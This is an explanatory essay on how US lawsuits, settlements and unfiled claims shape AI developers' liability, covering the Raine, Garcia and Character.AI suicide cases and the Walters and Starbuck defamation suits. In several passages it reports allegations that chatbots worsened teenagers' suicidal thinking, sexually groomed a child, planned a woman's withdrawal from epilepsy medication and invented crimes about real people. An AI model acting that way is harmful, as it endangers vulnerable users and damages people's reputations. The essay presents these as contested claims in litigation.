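# How Settlements, Unfiled Claims and Decisions Not to Sue Shape the Liability of AI Developers

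## How court rulings bind, and what is left when a case ends early

In the United States, a person who blames an AI system for injuring them, stating a falsehood about them or copying their work can sue its developer. If the claim succeeds, the developer pays, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to spend on safety beforehand. Most such claims never lead to a ruling that later courts must follow. The parties settle, the claimant drops the case or never files it, or a regulator reviews the facts and takes no action. Companies still use these outcomes to judge what they may have to pay for.

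Congress has passed no general law on AI liability, so judges rely on older law. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI mattered to the dispute, and found that judges mostly applied existing doctrines. Intellectual property made up 29% of the opinions sorted by topic, and harmful conduct, which includes negligence and deliberate injury, made up 8%. The 8% figure is a poor guide to how often AI hurts people, because the sample includes only disputes in which a federal judge wrote an opinion. It leaves out claims that settled in their first month and all state court cases, which include many of the chatbot suits.

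### One claim, stage by stage

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used its chatbot, ChatGPT. Their case is convenient to follow, at least through the early stages.

Many injury claims begin with a demand letter, sent before any court is involved, that asserts a legal claim and asks for payment or a change of conduct. If the company pays at that point, no public record exists and later claimants have nothing to cite.

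The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, which opened the lawsuit, contains seven claims: two of strict product liability (for a defective design and for a failure to warn), two of negligence on the same grounds, one under California's unfair competition law, one for wrongful death, and a "survival action". A wrongful death claim compensates the family for its own loss, while a survival action carries on the claim the dead person would have had. A complaint is public, and lawyers in later cases can use it as a template, but it consists of allegations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death.

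A defendant can also try to end the case at the outset with a motion to dismiss, which California's courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative California ruling, Judge Marcella McLaughlin (2023) had to accept for the time being an allegation that the Uber app is a "product", and left the question of evidence for later. So when a company loses such a motion, the court has not found that it did anything wrong. OpenAI filed a motion of this kind in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

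Some early rulings are even less informative about liability. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out a murder-suicide case against OpenAI, but the argument he rejected was about a separate suit the family had already filed in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

A claim that survives a motion to dismiss goes into discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A developer may have to hand over internal test results and staff messages about known risks. Discovery produces facts but doesn't set precedent, and protective orders often keep those facts confidential.

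The next stage is summary judgment, where the judge looks at the evidence and decides the case without a trial if the facts that matter are not really in dispute. OpenAI won a defamation case this way in 2025. According to Chelle and Ahmad (2026) in *AI Regulation Report*, a Georgia trial court held that readers could not reasonably take ChatGPT's false output about the claimant, Mark Walters, as a statement of fact, partly because of the product's repeated disclaimers. The reasoning in such a ruling can help later defendants, but no other court has to accept it.

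At trial, a jury usually decides the facts and the amount of damages. Juries normally don't give reasons for their verdicts, so a verdict sets no precedent. But if a jury has found a product defective and the judgment is final, a judge may stop the same company from disputing the defect when a new claimant sues. Verdicts also suggest how other juries might decide similar claims. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* notes that juries found against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, though those cases were about social media, not chatbots.

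Only the last stage, the appeal, can produce law that binds other courts. A claimant can appeal immediately if the judge dismisses the whole case, but a company that loses a motion to dismiss generally has to wait until the case is over, and many cases settle before then. The first binding rulings in a new field are therefore likely to involve claims that judges dismissed early. In social media law, for example, a California appeals court agreed with a lower court that four school districts could not pursue negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and others, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

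### Which rulings other courts must follow

A binding precedent is a higher court's ruling on a point of law that lower courts in the same system must follow. Trial judges have no authority over one another, so their rulings do not bind other trial judges. When McLaughlin turned down a request from the defendants in the Uber case, she quoted a 1997 appellate decision stating that "a written trial court ruling has no precedential value." The federal rule is similar. In a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the US Supreme Court stated that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges in the district, or even the same judge in a later case.

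Such an order can still be persuasive authority, meaning that other courts may cite and follow it if they find its reasoning good. That can matter a lot when there is no other authority. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) raised the possibility that judges will set "de facto standards" for AI through their rulings. Several trial judges agreeing with one another might set such standards, but the next judge would be free to disagree.

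Even a binding ruling would have limited reach, because injury claims rest mainly on state law. California's appellate courts settle what negligence means only for California. A federal appeals court that hears a Florida injury case has to predict how Florida's supreme court would rule, and Florida's courts can later disagree. Only the US Supreme Court can give the whole country one answer to a question of federal law, such as whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

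A settlement is a contract in which the claimant gives up the claim in return for money or promises, usually with no admission of fault. No judge or jury decides the disputed facts or law through the settlement. In a class action, the judge must approve the terms as fair but does not rule on who was right. Federal evidence rules bar a later claimant from using the settlement to prove that the company was liable. The lawsuit typically ends in a dismissal with prejudice, which stops the same claimant from bringing the same claim again but has no effect on anyone else. Orders the judge issued before the settlement usually stay on the record as persuasive authority.

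### What a claimant has to prove

Six kinds of claim account for most of the private suits in this field. The details vary from state to state.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and fell below the standard of care (the precautions a court expects of a reasonable developer), and this caused a foreseeable injury |
| Defective design | The system is a product, its design was unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused the injury. Carelessness is not formally required |
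| Failure to warn | The developer knew or should have known of a risk that users would not see, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
| Deceptive practices | The company made a claim or left something out in a way likely to mislead consumers. Private claimants usually must show a loss as well |
| Defamation | The output contained a false statement of fact about the claimant, reached someone else and damaged the claimant's reputation, and the company was at least negligent. Public figures must prove that it knew of the falsity or recklessly ignored it |
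| Copyright infringement | The claimant owns a valid copyright and the developer copied protected material. The developer can answer that the copying was fair use |

Early on, defamation suits were as common as injury suits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed six of each in November 2025. The Walters ruling has not ended the defamation suits. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported.

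In the injury suits, claimants must show that a chatbot is a product before they can use the second row of the table. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. In May 2025, the federal trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The dispute also raises the question of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. AEI's commentator thinks it does, which would defeat most injury claims. By October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users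 post, covers text that an AI generates, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

Causation is probably the hardest thing to prove. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a "but-for" test (would the harm have happened without the defendant's conduct?) and a foreseeability test. A suicide has many contributing factors, and OpenAI's answer to the Raines contests causation under the first test. In Northeastern University's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026), the media scholar John Wihbey said of such causal theories, "It is not that easy to prove that." On the second test, *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that when neither the user nor the developer could foresee the specific way the harm came about, foreseeability becomes a fiction that courts apply after the fact.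 Courts often require only that the general type of harm be foreseeable. The paper concedes that this helps to establish a duty of care, but argues that it cannot settle how to split the fault between the user and the developer.

That split determines how much a claimant recovers. Suppose the injury is worth $100,000 and the jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim. Under comparative negligence, the victim can recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, which a few states keep, the victim gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants written cases of harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault. About 36% of them put part of it on the AI system itself, which is not a legal person and can't pay. When the researchers told participants to divide the fault again without the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the relevant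 answers, depending on the counting method. The participants worked alone online, without lawyers or other jurors, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. Still, the results suggest that a company can't easily predict what it will owe, even when the facts are clear.

### The number of binding rulings so far

For injuries that people attribute to chatbots, that number appears to be zero. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court records and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. He found one substantive ruling, the Garcia order, which a trial judge issued in a case that later settled. His survey is limited because an app company published it and because it covers only the cases he could read on federal dockets or on the websites of state attorneys general.

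That leaves out much of what is happening in California's state courts, where a large group of cases against OpenAI is now before one judge in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, from an organisation that represents some of the families, explains that the cases share questions of law and fact. The order that grouped them, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is procedural. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the request for coordination did not address the merits either. The judge's eventual decisions will matter a great deal to the families in the group but will not bind any court outside it unless someone appeals.

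New suits are being filed faster than courts are ruling. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more against OpenAI on 16 October. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed the schedule she followed to come off her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In November, Punjabi Jagran's *13 ਸਾਲਾ ਬੱਚੀ ਨੇ Gemini AI ਤੋਂ ਮੰਗੀ ਮਦਦ* (2026) reported that the family of a 13-year-old girl had sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had worsened her mental state and incited her to suicide. No verdict against a chatbot developer over an injury was known by early December.

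### When an expectation works like a rule

When no binding law exists, a developer's lawyers look at what happened to other companies to estimate expected liability, which is the chance of having to pay for a harm multiplied by the amount. A 2% chance of paying $10 million comes to $200,000, and a precaution that costs much more than that is hard to justify on legal grounds alone. A settlement elsewhere in the industry can change the lawyers' estimate of either the chance or the amount.

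An informal liability rule is an expectation about what a developer will have to pay for or change. It comes from settlements, threats or non-enforcement rather than from a binding decision, and some writers call it soft law. Many settlements never create such a rule. An outcome works as a rule only if companies know of it, expect the same treatment next time, and change their conduct because of it.

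A quiet payment after a demand letter can't guide other companies, because nobody outside the deal hears of it. When a public lawsuit ends in a confidential settlement, competitors learn that the company paid, but not how much. They must then judge whether the same thing is likely to happen again, and the advice that lawyers publish is decent evidence of that judgment. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the attorney Lena Kempe told AI companies to stress-test their models for harmful outputs and keep records of the results. She based this advice on trial-level orders that set no binding precedent. She also took Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement as a sign that licensing is becoming safer than litigation.

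It is much harder to establish that a claim caused a change in conduct. The lawyer Meetali Jain urged one bereaved couple to sue OpenAI, arguing that lawsuits work where publicity does not. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) gives the precedent behind her advice: after the Garcia litigation, Character.AI changed its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots. But since November 2025 New York has required companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services, and California has a similar law. A company that adds a crisis referral may simply be obeying the law. Barring children goes beyond those duties, so litigation is a more plausible cause of that change, though bad press could also explain it.

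Informal rules have three sources, which can raise or lower expected liability. Settlements usually raise it, because they show that someone paid.

Unfiled claims tend to lower AI developers' liability, though it can be unclear why nobody sued. The harm may be rare, or the victims may lack money, proof or a lawyer willing to take the case. Sometimes the threat of a lawsuit is public even though no lawsuit follows. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been in prison for bribery.

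Non-enforcement is a regulator's or prosecutor's decision not to bring or continue a case it could pursue, or not to keep an existing order in force. Companies can learn from it what officials will tolerate for now, but unless the agency has promised otherwise, later officials can bring the same kind of case against another company.

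## Why companies settle some claims and fight others

A developer that has estimated its expected liability on a claim can work out the most it should pay to settle, and the claimant can work out the least it should accept. Comparing the two amounts shows whether a settlement is possible.

### The settlement range

Suppose a woman sues an AI developer over an injury, and both sides agree that a win would bring her $10 million. She puts her chance of winning at 30% and expects to spend $0.5 million on the trial. A trial is then worth 30% × $10 million − $0.5 million = $2.5 million to her, so she should accept any offer above that.

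The company estimates her chance of winning at 20% and expects to spend $1.5 million on its defence. On average, a trial would cost it 20% × $10 million + $1.5 million = $3.5 million, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount to settle. The settlement range is therefore $2.5 million to $3.5 million, and any amount within it leaves both sides better off than a trial would. The exact amount depends on how well each side bargains.

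The claimant in this example rates her chance of winning higher than the company does, but a deal is still possible because a trial would cost the two sides a combined $2 million. Klerman and Lee give the general condition in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If settling costs nothing, a case goes to trial when the gap between the two sides' estimates of the claimant's chance of winning is larger than the combined trial costs divided by the damages. Here the gap is 10 percentage points and the threshold is 20. If the claimant put her chance at 45%, her minimum would be $4 million, which is more than the company would be willing to pay.

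Prescott and Spier (2016), in *A Comprehensive Theory of Civil Settlement*, say this kind of mutual optimism is an important reason settlement talks fail, and they cite experiments in which self-serving judgments of a dispute made people less likely to settle. They also note that the parties can settle part of a case. In a "high-low agreement", the claimant accepts a cap on damages in return for a guaranteed minimum, and the trial goes ahead. That could suit a developer that wants a court ruling but fears a very large verdict.

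The arithmetic assumes that both sides care only about the average outcome. A company with hundreds of claims may come close to that, but a family with one claim usually doesn't. Many people would take a certain $2 million over a 30% chance of $10 million, so the lowest settlement a family would accept is often less than the formula gives.

### When one side knows more

Trials can also happen when nobody is too optimistic. *Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) explains a 1984 model by the economist Lucian Bebchuk in which one party has information that the other lacks.

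Suppose the trial costs are the same and both sides agree that the claimant has a 25% chance of winning. Only she knows how badly the product hurt her. To the company, any amount of damages from $4 million to $16 million is equally likely. It makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the model, its best offer is $2.5 million, which is 25% of the lowest possible damages plus the company's own trial costs. Claimants with damages of up to $12 million accept, because a trial would bring them no more than $2.5 million on average after their own costs. The other third go to court. The company could have settled with them too if it had known their damages, but raising the offer to everyone would have overpaid the claimants who were willing to accept $2.5 million.

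In AI cases, the company often knows more than the claimant about its own fault because it holds the test results and staff messages. According to Klerman and Lee, when defendants are better informed, those who know they are likely to lose accept the claimant's offer, and those who go to trial tend to have good defences.

### How jurors' views of fault move the range

Both sides' estimates are partly guesses about what a jury would do. In a November 2026 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors often put part of the blame on the AI system itself. Each participant read two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and deleted business data. In the first of three rounds, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system.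 In the second, they were told that the system could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again. In the third, they learned the legal rules for converting fault into payments, and a calculator showed them the payments as they revised their percentages.

Their estimate of how often blame moved to the victim or the user ranges from 27% to 73% because there are two ways to count it. The higher figure assumes that the company should have taken over the AI system's whole share of the blame, so it counts the 71 of 97 answers in which some of that share went to the user (31), the victim (23) or both (17). The lower figure counts only the 26 of 95 answers in which the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share.

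Three participants first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed, and the table shows how those answers would affect the value of a claim for a $10 million injury.

| Second answer (victim / company / user) | Company's bill if it owes only its own share | Company's largest possible bill under joint and several liability |
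|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $5.5 million | $9.0 million |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $4.7 million | $8.8 million |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $3.0 million | $7.5 million |

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award, minus the victim's own share of the fault, from any one defendant. If a user and an AI company are both at fault and the user has no money, the company pays the user's share too. A state's rule on shared fault can therefore affect a settlement more than the choice of jurors does. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, applies joint and several liability when more than one company is liable for the same damage.

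Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether jurors would change their findings once they knew the financial consequences. Some of the rules have a cutoff, such as a bar on any compensation for a victim who bears half the fault. Among answers from people told of such a rule, 10 of 258 crossed the cutoff in the third round, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Pooled, they shifted final answers in the victim's favour by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 7.6. A lawyer pricing a claim can therefore apply the state's rule to the likely percentages without expecting jurors to adjust their findings to offset it.

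The paper concludes that legislators should apply joint and several liability to companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. That would protect victims when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves. None of the four cases resembles the suicide suits, where jurors may react very differently.

### What a ruling is worth to a repeat litigant

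The example so far involves only one claim, but a developer with millions of users also has to consider how a ruling would affect other claims. Suppose a loss would cost the company $40 million in other claims and a win would save it $5 million. These figures are guesses about how later claimants, judges and juries would react, because a trial judge's ruling binds no other court.

The company has a 20% chance of losing, so avoiding the loss is worth another $8 million to it (20% × $40 million). Settling also gives up a probable win, which costs it $4 million (80% × $5 million). The most it would pay to settle therefore rises from $3.5 million to $7.5 million. The least the claimant would accept stays at $2.5 million, because she gets nothing from other people's cases. If her lawyer understands what the company fears, she may be able to get far more than her own claim is worth.

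The same stakes can make a company refuse to settle. If its chance of losing is 5%, the single-claim calculation puts the most it would pay to settle at $2 million. The risk to other claims adds $2 million, but the value of the likely win subtracts $4.75 million, which leaves the maximum below zero. The company would then rather go to trial than have the claimant drop the claim for nothing. With these figures, the effect on other claims makes the company more willing to settle if its chance of losing is above about 11%, and more willing to fight if it is lower.

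This calculation leaves out the additional lawsuits that may follow if other people hear of a settlement. Daughety and Reinganum report that when the parties can also bargain over secrecy, they are more likely to settle and the expected payment is higher, because the company is partly paying for silence.

In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter described how frequent litigants choose which cases to settle. He divided the parties to lawsuits into "one shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who are there all the time, as *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer recounts. A repeat player can "play for rules" by settling cases that might set an unfavourable precedent and fighting those that might set a favourable one. A one shotter has no use for a precedent and will normally accept money instead. Galanter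 therefore expected precedent to shift gradually in the repeat players' favour.

How much repeat playing matters in practice is disputed. Lempert argued in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown it to be important in litigation, or even shown that the "haves" come out ahead there. In AI cases, the claimants' side also has repeat players, since the same few law firms and advocacy groups represent many of the families and care about precedent. But the client decides whether to settle, so a lawyer who wants a ruling can't turn down an offer that the family wants to accept.

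### Which disputes reach a ruling

According to Prescott and Spier, generally under 3% of filed cases reach a trial verdict. In a study of 385,000 motor and general liability insurance claims, about 12% became lawsuits or led the insurer to spend money on litigation, and about 0.6% went to trial or arbitration. Many of the rest don't settle either, because judges end many lawsuits on motions. Klerman and Lee think the American settlement rate is about two-thirds. In other countries, it is often 20% or lower.

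*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) argued that the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In its model, each case lies at some distance from the line between liability and no liability, and each side estimates that distance with some error. If the claimant thinks her case is exactly on the line, and the company's estimate is one standard error less favourable to her, she sees a 50% chance of winning and the company sees 16%. That 34-point gap exceeds the 20-point threshold in the example above, so they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard errors further in the company's favour, the claimant would see about a 2% chance and the company about 0.1%. They would still disagree as much about the facts, but their predictions of the outcome would differ by only about two points, so they would have little reason to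 go to trial. The same applies to strong claims, so in this model the cases left for trial are the close ones.

Priest and Klein predicted from this that if both sides have equal stakes, claimants should win about half of all trials, regardless of the law. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this. They also report weak evidence for a related prediction that matters more here, that claimants win less often when the defendant has more to lose. In one study the difference was 3.8%.

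The basic claim that settlement is selective has held up much better. When medical experts reviewed malpractice files, they found that 10% of the claims that involved a real error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. Insurers and doctors tended to settle the valid claims and fight the rest. But the stronger cases aren't always the ones that settle. In thirteenth-century England, juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the private prosecutions that were litigated and in 37% of those that the parties had tried to settle. A study of New York City injury cases found almost no selection.

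Malpractice claims are probably the closest of the three to claims against AI developers, since both are modern injury claims that depend on technical facts the defendant usually knows better than the claimant. If AI claims follow the same pattern, court rulings will make developers' legal position look safer than it is. For example, the absence of any judgment against a chatbot company over a death is weak evidence that such claims would fail, because companies have the most reason to settle the strongest ones.

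### Two defamation claims

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist, Fred Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. Judge Tracie Cason denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, 2024, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*). OpenAI kept fighting, and Cason granted it summary judgment on 19 May 2025.

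Cason's finding that a reader could not take the output as fact rested on both the disclaimers and Riehl's own reaction. According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl did not believe the accusation and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had invented it. Cason also had other grounds for ruling against Walters. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would make things up. Cason answered that this theory would make even a careful developer liable for every mistake its language model made. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages and was not seeking any.

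OpenAI probably fought this claim, which involved no damages, because of the precedent it could set. The claim was weak, so OpenAI was unlikely to lose. The theory behind it was dangerous because ChatGPT can produce false statements about anyone, and a win would help OpenAI against others who might sue. Settling might have been cheaper. OpenAI could in principle have offered anything up to its remaining legal costs, which must have been considerable with at least six lawyers from three firms on the case.

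OpenAI's lawyers presented it that way. Wilson Sonsini (2025) called the order "precedent-setting", although it binds no other court. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit was terrible, wrote that "we can only glean limited insights" from it. But he thought that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a claim, most suits of this kind will fail. He also thought that because the judge measured OpenAI against industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets, small developers may find the same test harder to pass.

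Robby Starbuck's claim against Meta ended differently. Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in April 2025, alleging that Meta's chatbot had repeatedly and falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. CNN's Clare Duffy reported in August that the two sides had settled and that Starbuck would advise Meta on preventing bias in its AI. Their joint statement, printed in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*, does not give a sum of money. In it, the two sides say Meta has made "tremendous strides" on accuracy since the talks began, and they promise to work together on political bias and false output.

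An advisory role costs a company of Meta's size very little and may be worth a lot to an activist, so the two sides can reach a deal even when they are far apart on money. Starbuck could also hurt Meta outside court. He had already run successful social media campaigns against Walmart and Harley-Davidson, and Meta may have seen some value in avoiding one. That is speculation, but a model that counts only damages and legal fees would leave out this possible benefit.

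In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false statements by its Bard and Gemini systems, including accusations of sexual assault. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, his complaint alleges that he tried several times to resolve the matter and that Google "sat back and did nothing". Walters, by contrast, never made the retraction request that punitive damages required. A company that keeps producing a false statement after someone complains will find it harder to deny that it knew.

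Google chose to fight, with the firm that had won for OpenAI. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied its motion to dismiss on 24 July. According to Leonard (2026), in *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, the judge put off the new legal questions and applied ordinary defamation precedents. She even left open Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately built bias against him into its AI, although his source was the chatbot itself. It is easy to get past this stage in Delaware, where the rules on what a complaint must contain are unusually permissive (Volokh and Bambauer), so the ruling is weak evidence of who would win at trial. But it allows discovery, which makes fighting more expensive and could turn up evidence that helps Starbuck. The most Google would pay to settle is therefore probably higher now than before the ruling.

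### Objections to settlement, and the replies

If companies settle the claims they might lose, courts get fewer chances to say what the law requires. Fiss (1984) made the classic version of this complaint in *Against Settlement*, arguing that a judge's job is to interpret the values in the constitution and statutes and make reality conform to them, and that ending a dispute between two parties does neither. He also objected that a rich defendant can settle for less than a claim is worth when a poor claimant can't pay for a long case or needs money at once.

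Defenders of settlement usually reply that it is cheaper and faster, and often what claimants want. The two defamation cases support this. Walters spent almost two years in court and got nothing. Starbuck settled with Meta in a little over three months, and the deal included a role that no court would have ordered Meta to give him. *The Public Value of Settlement*, by Issacharoff and Robert Klonoff, adds that settling repeated harms on a large scale also benefits the public, because it compensates many people, deters bad conduct and keeps regulators from having a monopoly on enforcement. The article also notes the rise since 1984 of powerful law firms that represent claimants, which makes Fiss's picture of a helpless claimant less typical than it was.

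These replies are persuasive about compensation, but they don't answer Fiss's point about law. That point matters more for chatbot injuries, on which there are no binding rulings, than in an area like car accidents, where courts decided the main questions long ago and one more settlement leaves the law no less clear. A family that accepts an AI developer's offer is making a sensible choice for itself, but the next family still has to argue from scratch that a chatbot is a product.

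In *Coercive Settlements*, Bachar addresses the other half of Fiss's complaint, the fairness of the bargain. Courts generally refuse to reopen a settlement unless there was fraud or a mistake both sides shared. Bachar argues that some settlements deserve more suspicion, and uses confidential ones as her example. A claimant's agreement to stay silent may reflect coercion if other factors are present: the defendant's power or authority, unequal information, the context of the dispute, and time pressure. She compares such settlements to plea bargains, where scholars have worried about coercion for much longer.

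These pressures lower the bottom of the settlement range, which is the least the claimant will accept. That alone doesn't make a deal coercive, since an injured person with bills to pay may freely prefer less money now. Bachar's factors are more useful for deciding which settlements to examine than for condemning a particular one. A bereaved family negotiating with an AI developer faces several of these factors at once, but when the terms are secret, as in the Character.AI settlements, outsiders have little to examine.

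## Confidential settlements over injury: the Character.AI cases

Character.AI is an app where people create AI characters and chat with them. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. In January 2026 the company, both founders and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits from families who blamed the app for harm to their children. The terms are confidential. Nine months later Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Its court papers contain a good deal about its finances but not what the families received.

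### Garcia's lawsuit and the order of May 2025

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, when he was 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October in a federal court in Florida. Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes the case as the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. Garcia alleged wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair business practices, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Google was a defendant because it had rehired both founders in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology. Garcia argued that Google had helped to create that technology.

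On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She let the wrongful death claim proceed, along with a claim under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, Bloomberg Law reported in *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct.

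Conway treated the app as a product, but not the ideas expressed in it, so a missing age check could be a design defect while a character's opinion could not. Many of the families' complaints fall between the two. If a character flirts with a child, a lawyer can describe this as behavior the company designed or as something one character happened to say, and the order gives later judges little help in choosing.

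Conway also left open whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The defendants argued that it does, and warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. According to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". But she accepted that users have a right to receive the output, and that the company can assert this right on their behalf. This helps the company because a chatbot has no free speech rights of its own, and the company doesn't have to identify a speaker if its defence rests on users' rights.

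The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, called Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and pointed out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The analogy to other media is reasonable but imperfect. A novelist chooses the words that every reader gets, while a chatbot composes its replies for a single user, and nobody at the company picks the words or reads them first. A court could find that this makes no difference, since the user still receives ideas and may want to receive them. Conway's order doesn't settle the question.

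The decision meant that the defendants had to go through discovery or settle, and Character Technologies had no automatic right to appeal at that stage. The decision set no binding precedent, because Conway is a trial judge. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law Project, one of Garcia's lawyers, nevertheless said it "sets a new precedent for legal accountability", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

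### The five settlements

Families filed three more cases in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York, over a suicide, a suicide attempt and sexual content (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). In one complaint, the family's lawyers wrote that the app's makers had marketed it to children and "walked away a billion dollars richer" (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025).

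On 7 January 2026 a filing in Garcia's case showed that she had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas and Google. KEYT reported that the same defendants had settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or, with good cause, reopen the case. Character.AI and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, who represented all five families, declined to comment on the agreement, though AEI's commentator notes that Bergman's firm and the company issued a joint statement.

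The secrecy covers less than it may seem to.

| Item | Who can see it | What a later claimant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The families' complaints | Anyone | Copy the legal claims and the description of the app, then prove the facts again |
| The May 2025 order | Anyone | Cite it as persuasive authority |
| The names of the defendants that settled, and the joint statement | Anyone | Point out in negotiations that Google and the founders settled too |
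| The sums, and each defendant's share | The parties, their lawyers and any judge who approved a deal | Nothing directly |
| Promises other than money, if there were any | The same people | Nothing, unless a visible change to the app reveals one |
| Evidence from discovery that nobody filed in court | The parties and their lawyers | Ask for it again in a new case |

Public statements that a family made before settling also remain available. In September 2025, for example, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son, and cited her own complaint in the written testimony. Anyone can still read the testimony and the complaint, but they contain one side's account, which no court has tested.

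When the injured child is alive, a judge usually learns the settlement amount, because in most states a parent can't settle a child's injury claim without court approval. The judge checks that the sum is fair, that the lawyers' fees are reasonable and that someone will keep the money safe until the child is an adult. When a child has died, the claim belongs to the estate and the family, and the need for court approval often depends on whether another minor is due a share. These reviews protect children from unfair settlements, but the public learns little from them because judges often let the parties file the figures under seal.

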